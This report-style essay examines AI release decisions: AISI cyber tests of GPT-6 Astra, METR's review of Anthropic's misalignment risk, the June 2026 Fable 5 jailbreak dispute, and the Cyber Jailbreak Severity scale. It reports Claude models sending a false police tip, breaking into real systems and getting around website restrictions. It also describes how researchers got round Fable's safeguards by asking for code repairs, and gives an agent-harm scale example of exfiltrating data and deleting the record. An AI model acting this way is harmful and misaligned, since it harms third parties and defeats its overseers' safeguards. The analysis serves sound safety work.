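| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs could come from a true success rate as low as 78%, but even half that rate would be alarming at $168 an attempt. No staff defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI still concluded that the results supported the rating for both models.

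The evidence came late for a release decision. AISI published it three months after GPT-6 Astra's launch and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's, though it had tested the second model before release. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure what they can do but can't show whether the safeguards were good enough to justify release.

### Checking Anthropic's own account

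Anthropic publishes its overall judgement of danger in periodic risk reports. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' wishes as low, up from "very low" in February. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

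The reasons behind the verdict matter more than the verdict itself, because capability was rising quickly and an argument that depends on models being weak no longer holds when they improve. A triage manager who looked only at the verdict would see agreement and close the matter. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

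Anthropic's disclosures give some reason for METR's caution. In July 2026 one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases with others in which Claude got around restrictions on real websites, and says they had minimal impact. The company notified the agencies involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

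The false tip was a minor fault because it did little harm. Kaner would have told the tester to look for a worse symptom of the same error. The more serious problem here was that a model could contact the police and nobody at the company noticed for weeks. A tip that accused a real person might have been harder to ignore.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another delay. It covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, after a setup error connected it to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed some transcripts. Anthropic discovered the fourth case, from January, only in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, so the review helped even before it was written. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

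A safeguard can also be missing without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Red-teaming those classifiers would not have revealed that part of the company's traffic never passed through them.

### Thresholds and triage meetings

In a triage meeting, people weigh each finding against the others and against the work needed to fix it. This suits a product that gets a thousand complaints a day, most of them about small harms that differ in how often they occur and how hard they are to fix. They can bargain, find workarounds and change their minds the next week. They are much worse at judging a small chance of an enormous harm to people outside the company. Because the deadline is certain and the disaster probably won't happen, each decision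 to go ahead can look reasonable on its own.

A threshold removes some of that bargaining because the company decides before the deadline what it will do if a model can, for example, attack well-protected networks without help. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had this ability, it had to decide which safeguards the model needed, but nobody had to prove from scratch that the ability was dangerous. The public can also compare what the company does with what it promised.

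Thresholds work only for dangers that someone thought of in advance, and no capability threshold covered GPT-4o's flattery. Thresholds also treat two nearly identical models differently if one falls just above the line. People can disagree about where a model falls, since "many" well-protected systems might mean five or fifty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among its changes since the previous report. There can be good reasons for such changes, since early thresholds were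 partly guesswork, but a company should explain them, as a manager would have to if she redefined "fatal" just before a triage meeting.

Most developers need both thresholds and meetings to make release decisions. They should use a threshold when the possible harm is catastrophic and can decide other cases in a meeting, provided that a tester with a worrying impression but no statistics can still get the launch postponed while someone investigates. OpenAI's May 2025 rules come close to this.

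Outsiders will still have trouble checking the result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. For now a reviewer mostly assesses the developer's judgement, using evidence the developer chose to share. In all these cases the developer made the final decision, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable 5.

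## The dispute over the Fable 5 finding in June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new Mythos model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help, and Anthropic wanted its partners to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On June 9, it released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to trusted Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had used. When those safeguards blocked a cybersecurity question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it.

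Both models were offline three days later because of one red-team report, by researchers at Amazon, which is among Anthropic's largest investors.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about his researchers' finding |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
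| June 15 | Government researchers and Anthropic's technical staff meet in Washington |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

### From Amazon to the Commerce Department

*The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), gives the fullest account of how the finding was reported. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable just after its launch when they found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models.

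Other accounts differ. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy raised only broad concerns about advanced models. An anonymous source told the blogger that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to help review the finding. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's safeguards.

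At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut everyone off. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant the model couldn't remain available, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

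### What the report is said to have shown

Amazon has not published the report, so descriptions of it come from people who have read it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, gives more detail in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity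 weaknesses* (2026), that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software.

A repair can still help an attacker. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so someone who asks for repairs to another company's code may learn where that code is weak. But programmers routinely make the same request for good reasons.

### Why officials were worried

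Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable ran on the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's dangerous abilities. Even if one person gets past the safeguards and does something harmless, the next person may do harm. thezvi, who opposed the government's order, compares this to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the keepers should worry about the escape however little the bear ate.

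David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made a similar case in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic disputes the refusal, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never declined to fix anything.

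Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with how well the jailbreak worked. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters reporters Freifeld and Shepardson. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. If that was the real reason, fixing the jailbreak wouldn't have been enough to end the lockdown, because a better classifier wouldn't strengthen the government's networks.

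Amazon has said almost nothing in its own defence. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask a large cloud provider about security risks and that Amazon doesn't discuss those conversations. Amazon did tell the developer first, as a responsible tester should. It also had a legitimate reason to warn the government about models in general, because its customers include many organizations that attackers would target.

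### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the shutdown. The company had reviewed a demonstration that showed a small number of known, minor flaws, and the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases by every leading developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

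By June 30 Anthropic had reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also asked eight models to produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

This is the most useful evidence either side has published, because it addresses what an attacker would gain, as FIRST's rules for CVSS also require. If a criminal can get the same answer from Kimi, taking Fable offline does not protect anyone from the misuse of that answer.

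The tests don't show what else the technique could have done. The flaws were so easy to find that models far weaker than Mythos found them too, so finding them doesn't show which model is most capable. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and it has not published the transcripts or said how many attempts each model needed. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is much less useful than one that succeeds every time.

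thezvi proposes a better experiment. Take real, unrepaired code with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and the weaker models can't. Ask people who don't know where the flaw is to attack the code, some using Fable with the reported technique and others using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the Fable group does no better, the technique adds nothing. If it does better, the officials were right to worry, whatever the original demonstration found. This would be Kaner's maximizing step. Anthropic's account describes no such test, and the government has released no test results at all.

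### An outside reviewer

Anthropic privately sent Moussouris the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, for its article *This Is How America Loses the AI Race*, that the company was not paying her. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, and she serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She said she was apparently the only outside expert who had read the paper.

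She concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work and that the researchers had not really bypassed anything. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and Luta Security argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at all three. She told the Washington Examiner that officials had misread the paper.

Her review deserves weight, but it isn't equivalent to one by an independent panel. Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years negotiating to narrow earlier export controls on security tools, so she was likely to be sceptical of new ones. Her article also mentions only scripts for testing repairs, while Anthropic later acknowledged code that demonstrated an exploit. She had told the Examiner that the scripts could be developed into such code, so she wasn't hiding that possibility, but anyone who read only her article would have underestimated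 the finding.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They knew from their own work what other models could do, so the letter supports Anthropic's comparison. But their signatures don't count as further reviews of the report, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read it.

Officials responded partly by attacking her politics. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether she described the paper accurately. Writing a few days after the shutdown, thezvi had seen nobody claim that she was lying or mistaken.

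The public still can't check her account against the paper, and it hasn't seen the NSA's assessment or learned what the other companies told officials. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak was "very serious" but that the details were classified, so officials may have had stronger evidence than the report Moussouris read. But Anthropic believes the report was the basis of the order, and nobody in government has publicly described a more dangerous result that outsiders could examine.

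### The safety margin and the new classifier

People disagreed about whether the finding was a jailbreak partly because of how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into three broad groups. Fable should answer benign requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. It should also refuse ambiguous requests, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker.

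A classifier makes mistakes near any boundary, so Anthropic sets it to also block some requests that are probably benign. The company calls this buffer a "safety margin". A request that slips past the classifier may then still be inside the margin, where an answer is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier release, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users.

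On this view, jailbreaks fall into three levels. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour. The most serious is the universal jailbreak. Anthropic rates every Fable jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

The distinction is sensible, since a block within the safety margin doesn't show that a request was dangerous. It also gives a developer an easy way to dismiss a report. Outsiders can't see where the margin ends, so after each finding a company could decide that the answer had been harmless and the block merely cautious. Kaner, Falk and Nguyen warned about managers who used the code "as designed" in this way. Here the finding was at least borderline, because finding vulnerabilities is Anthropic's own example of an ambiguous request that Fable should refuse. Moussouris was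 probably right that the answers were useful and mostly harmless, but the researchers were still right that a safeguard had failed to do what its makers intended.

Anthropic fixed it anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The fix depends heavily on that being true, because if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique, and a differently worded request might get through more often.

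The fix also makes Fable block more harmless requests during ordinary programming and send them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not said how many, so outsiders cannot work out how many legitimate users lose an answer for each attacker the classifier stops. Moussouris had predicted that a fix was impossible without weakening the model for defenders. Given the 99% figure, she seems to have been too pessimistic about whether a fix was possible, but she was right that it would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that routine programming is the daily work of defence and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos.

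The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, tested both the old and new safeguards. Its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, the only published source for this. If that judgement included the old safeguards, it counts against the claim that anyone could simply strip them away. But a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a gap, and CAISI's reported conclusion doesn't show how serious this gap was. In his announcement, as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick said only that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

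### The finding as a bug report

The report did well on replication because Anthropic reproduced the behaviour closely enough to compare eight other models and train a classifier against it. WIRED doesn't say whether the NSA ran a bypass or only believed that one was possible. No published account gives a failure rate.

Amazon's researchers also seem to have had a baseline, since Moussouris says they gave the same requests to Opus, which was already on general sale. It is unknown whether anyone told Bessent about this comparison. Anthropic's representatives made the same point to officials on June 12, before the models came down, but it didn't change the decision. An official later told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. That explanation was about each model as a whole and didn't address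 the comparison of what this technique got out of them.

Generalizing went worst, because the claim had become much broader by the time it reached the press. The published descriptions support a narrow claim, that one approach got Fable to find some known or planted flaws. An official told Axios that another company could jailbreak Mythos, though the researchers had been trying to get past Fable's safeguards. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which nothing released so far supports. The claim most likely grew as it passed from researchers to a chief executive, then to a cabinet secretary and the White House. Each of them may have passed on the alarming summary without the caveats the researchers would have included.

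Neither side kept a neutral tone. Officials spoke of recklessness, and one said of Anthropic, "They screwed us." Moussouris suggested printing T-shirts that mocked the order. In its first statement, Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and did not mention the exploit demonstration, which it disclosed on June 30. An official who already distrusted the company could reasonably have seen that statement as evasive.

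There was already plenty of distrust between the US government and Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, after Anthropic expanded the list of organizations with access to Mythos. Cindrea notes, in discussing defect reports, that people who expect a signal are quicker to detect one. Anthropic's staff expected the opposite, because they, outside organizations and the US and UK governments had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

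The finding reached people who could judge it, but in the wrong sequence. Anthropic's engineers heard about it first and could have started work on a classifier. CAISI, which already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, met the company's technical staff only on Monday, June 15, three days after the order. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should weigh such risks through formal assessments of models and their safeguards rather than rely on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

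### Whether officials could have waited

The published evidence largely supports the complaint that officials overstated the finding. Their best reply is that they couldn't have known on June 12 that they were overstating it. Waiting for proof that a bypass is dangerous may mean waiting for an attack, and by then a patient attacker could have learned a lot.

The formula for triage decisions shows the limits of this reply. In an invented example, each day without the model does one unit of harm, and each day with a dangerous bypass does 100. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. An official who put the chance at 5% on Friday afternoon would have been right to suspend the model at once. If testing on Monday lowered the estimate to 0.5%, the official should have restored the model that evening. So uncertainty can justify a quick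 suspension on little evidence, but it is a poor reason for a long one, and the controls lasted 18 days. Some of that time was spent building a classifier that was urgent only if the bypass was dangerous.

Haste doesn't explain the order's breadth either. It covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and nobody needed to jailbreak, so defenders lost their best tool because of a fault in a different product's safeguards. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters the order was "not well thought-out" because it barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from their own research. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) includes his remark and notes that some supporters of export controls on AI were puzzled too.

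Anthropic could have made the order unnecessary by taking Fable down for a few days, and thezvi thinks it should have. He considers the request baseless, but he argues that a future one may be well founded and that companies should be in the habit of complying first and arguing afterwards. If companies had that habit, however, officials could remove any company's product with a phone call. A suspension that ended after, say, 72 hours unless the government supplied written evidence would have protected the public over the weekend and still required the government to justify its request.

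The government let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" on June 26, in a letter quoted by Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. They report that OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. When the controls ended, Anthropic opened a new channel for reporting jailbreaks and said it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. That scale became Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

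## Common severity scales for jailbreaks

On June 30, 2026, the day the US government lifted its export controls, Anthropic listed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. In July, it expanded the criteria into an early draft of a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and asked outsiders to criticize it. Anthropic wants to give developers and governments common terms for discussing a jailbreak's risk. A developer could also use the scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

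Developers need to rank jailbreaks by severity because they can't fix every one. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible prompt. He published it in June 2026, the same month officials and Anthropic were arguing about a jailbreak with no agreed way to rate its severity.

CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. For example, it doesn't apply to a trick that gets a model to reveal its system prompt.

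### The four axes

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what it gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could become a real-world problem. The table combines the July draft with the criteria that Anthropic published in June.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get the same help from ordinary tools or weaker AI models | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
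| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability (a score of 0) | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough, or the technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret (a score of 0) | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

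Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, matters most and is scored from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the assessor stops and records the finding as "Informational" (CJS-0), however broad or easy the technique is.

The quality of the output also affects this score. If a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws in a program and only three are real, an attacker who can pick out those three already has much of the expertise the model was supposed to provide, so the gain is smaller than it appears.

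Anthropic gives two reasons for scoring breadth. First, an attacker with a broad technique can hit many targets. Second, most serious attacks take several steps, so a technique that helps with only one step leaves the attacker to manage the rest.

Ease of weaponization can be confused with capability gain because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in getting language models to cooperate. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist three weeks but produces an attack no human expert could have written would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A one-sentence prompt that gets a model to write a script any student could download would score low on capability gain and high on ease.

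An unreliable technique also scores lower on both axes. Mostly useless outputs reduce its capability gain, and the need for many retries reduces its ease of weaponization. These lower scores may be too generous to the developer, because retries don't always take much human effort. A technique that works 2% of the time needs about 34 tries for an even chance of success, and a short program can make those tries overnight. The attacker's main difficulty is recognizing which answer works, and in hacking, running it is often enough to tell.

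A jailbreak's discoverability score can change even if the model and the technique stay the same. A jailbreak that scores 0 because its finder has told only the developer will get the full score on the day someone posts it online. This is reasonable as a guide to urgency, but an assessor who gives a 0 also assumes that nobody else will find the technique independently.

### From four scores to one level

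The assessor adds the four scores and looks up the total in a table of levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A Critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a Low one if "several" means three, and 1,000 times as serious if it means ten. Either way, averaging the levels would be misleading, and two Mediums don't equal one Critical.

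The total sets a floor. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the scores underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and well-hidden critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to fix it soon.
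- It combines with other unfixed jailbreaks to create a much greater risk.

The second reason would seem odd to a software manager, because in triage a difficult fix is an argument for deferring a bug, and it affects priority, not severity. Anthropic correctly reasons that a jailbreak nobody can fix soon leaves the public exposed for longer. But the severity level then combines the harm a jailbreak can do with the time needed to fix it, and a reader can't tell which of them raised the level.

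The floor is meant to stop a manager with a deadline from arguing a level down, much as the project manager in Kaner, Falk and Nguyen could not change a tester's severity rating. But it protects only the total. A developer who wants a low level can instead score capability gain strictly, and a score of 0 there ends the process before any floor applies.

Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banking systems.

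### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep records of what they do. The research paper *Log4shell* traces the flaw to a feature that a user requested in 2013, which let Log4j look up information on other computers while writing a record. In December 2021, it emerged that an attacker could send a program specially written text and, when Log4j recorded it, make the program contact the attacker's server and run code. Oracle, whose products used Log4j, published a CVSS base score of 10.0 for the flaw, the highest possible.

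Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe because the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

The CVSS score is still 10.0. The two scores can differ because CVSS rates the damage an attacker can do through the flaw, while CJS rates how much a jailbreak helps an attacker who already has other tools.

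The example also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, even in 2021, because it works on one vulnerability. If it was also secret and hard to use, its total score could be modest even though it had exposed a large part of the internet. This case almost exactly matches Anthropic's first reason for raising a level.

### A baseline that moves

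The most serious objection to CJS is that a jailbreak's rated severity can fall while the danger to the public grows. Suppose several companies take turns releasing models, and each new model, once jailbroken, can break into five more of 100 test networks than its best rival. Assessors give each jailbreak a low score for capability gain because the rival is nearly as good. After ten releases, attackers can break into 50 more of the test networks than at the start, though no jailbreak was rated as serious.

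Anthropic uses a similar baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and it considers finding easier ones low-risk. As those other models improve, the scores will fall and fewer tasks will be forbidden.

The moving baseline has a good defence. Blocking an answer that criminals can get elsewhere, as with Amazon's finding, protects hardly anyone and takes a useful tool away from defenders. The extra help a jailbreak gives is the right thing to measure for a developer deciding what to fix this week. Anthropic also argues that when many models can find a flaw, it is better for Fable to find it too, so that someone can repair it.

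Log4Shell makes this defence look stronger than it is, because since 2021 attackers have gained other ways to find the flaw and defenders have gained a patch. CJS measures only the first change. If five public models can find a flaw that nobody has patched, jailbreaking a sixth gives attackers almost no new ability, but every system with that flaw is still at risk.

The defence also fails if every developer relies on it. Three companies may each give a jailbreak a 0 because the other two companies' models can do the same thing, and then none of them will fix it. If all three fixed it, attackers would lose the ability.

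Severity also depends on whether the rival models in the baseline have working safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by the nonprofit FAR.AI of what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. If assessors count what jailbroken rivals can do, the company with the weakest safeguards will lower the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks. A technique that broke every company's model could then score 0 on each. Assessors would do better to compare a jailbroken model with what its rivals do when their safeguards are working, though this is imperfect too, since an attacker with $300 can use a jailbroken rival.

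The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, called this problem the "baselining challenge" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and considered it an open question that might need a common approach across the industry. Developers could partly address it by publishing two scores for capability gain, one against today's tools and one against the tools of a fixed date, such as January 2026. The first score would help a triager, and the second would show whether jailbreaks in general were becoming more dangerous.

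Capability thresholds also help because most of them don't depend on what rival models can do. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do to well-protected systems, and a model that can do this meets the threshold even if other models reached it first. CJS was never meant to show whether a model has reached such a threshold, but an official who sees a long run of CJS-0 findings might think those findings do.

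### Adding up the scores

Scores on the four axes are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 for capability gain is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and a point for capability gain may not be equivalent to a point for discoverability. Adding the scores can therefore produce strange results.

Consider two invented jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
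|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Jailbreak B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Jailbreaks A and B have the same total, so they get the same level in the table. Jailbreak A gives as much help as a top expert would, but it is secret and hard to use. Jailbreak B gives moderate help and is slightly easier to find and use. A government would probably worry much more about A, particularly if another country's intelligence service had the patience to find it.

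Addition is less arbitrary than it looks if each point stands for a multiple, as Anthropic's remarks about exponential levels suggest. Expected harm depends roughly on how much damage one attack can do, how many kinds of target it works on, how likely an attacker is to get it working, and how many attackers have it. These factors multiply:

Harm ≈ *G* × *B* × *W* × *D*

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

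log(Harm) ≈ log *G* + log *B* + log *W* + log *D*

If each score is a rough logarithm, adding the scores is the correct way to combine them, because it multiplies the underlying quantities. The stop rule also fits, because a gain of zero makes the whole product zero. A 0 on any other axis has to mean "very little" rather than "none", or it would end the scoring too.

This works only if a point multiplies harm by the same amount on every axis. Suppose each point of capability gain multiplies harm by ten, and each point on any other axis only doubles it. Jailbreak A's harm is then 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000, and jailbreak B's is 10² × 2 × 2 × 2 = 800. A is 25 times as harmful as B, even though the scale rates them equal. An assessor can correct this by raising A's level, but only after noticing the problem.

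Anthropic and its partners could set the weights by fitting them to experts' ratings, as FIRST did with the constants in CVSS. They could ask experts to sort fifty past jailbreaks into five levels without seeing the axis scores, then choose the weights that best reproduce the experts' order. They should also have two people score each jailbreak separately, since people who report the same software bug often disagree about its severity.

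FAR.AI's tests suggest that the dollar cost of a reliable jailbreak could replace some of the ordinal scores. It covers much of what CJS measures through ease of weaponization and discoverability, and $300 is less open to interpretation than a score of 2. The cost doesn't show how much an attacker gains, so it could replace at most those two axes.

### What the jailbroken model can reach

CJS rates a technique, but the harm also depends on where someone uses it. Resilient Cyber argues that any jailbreak scale will have to account for which systems the model can reach, what data it can read and what it can do without a person's approval.

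*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale for what a model does with such access. It has seven levels, L0 to L6, and grades an AI agent by the worst thing it actually did. At L0, the agent carries out only the user's harmless request or refuses the attacker's instructions. To place an action between L0 and L6, a program checks the log for use of special privileges, then for actions outside the agent's assigned area, and then for whether anyone could undo the result. The program raises the level to L6 if the agent's actions got steadily more serious. In the example of L6, an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it.

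The researchers applied the scale to AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for AI agents, and found three cases in which a plain success rate led to the wrong decision. In one, a defence had a reported attack success rate of zero, but the agent still took an action outside its permitted area. They also asked a panel of leading language models to grade the logs. The panel mostly ranked the cases in the same order as the program did, but its members tended to miss chains of escalating actions. These are the worst cases on the scale, so a developer who used only AI graders would get the least reliable grades for them.

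The developer of a model usually can't do this grading for its customers, because it doesn't know what each of them has connected to the model. Anthropic could reasonably answer that CJS rates the technique and that each customer has to work out the rest. CVSS works the same way, in that the supplier provides a base score and the customer adjusts it. Resilient Cyber points out that most organizations never adjusted their CVSS scores and expects the same to happen with jailbreaks. A developer could make customers more likely to adjust the ratings by publishing each CJS level with one or two sentences on which customers should worry, such as those whose agents can change live systems without approval.

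The action scale can't replace CJS because it covers only actions such as sending, deleting or changing something. It doesn't cover an agent writing a working exploit and showing it to a criminal.

### Who should own the scale

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners are drafting CJS themselves. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software suppliers run their own scoring systems for flaws, and expects it to raise the same doubts about credibility.

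The timing gives the doubts some basis. Anthropic published the four criteria in the same post as its tests showing that weaker models could match what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. By Anthropic's first criterion, the finding that led to its models going offline would count for little or nothing. The criterion is still sensible, and Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is helping to write the scale. But a company that chooses criteria while its own case is open will naturally think of ones that favor it.

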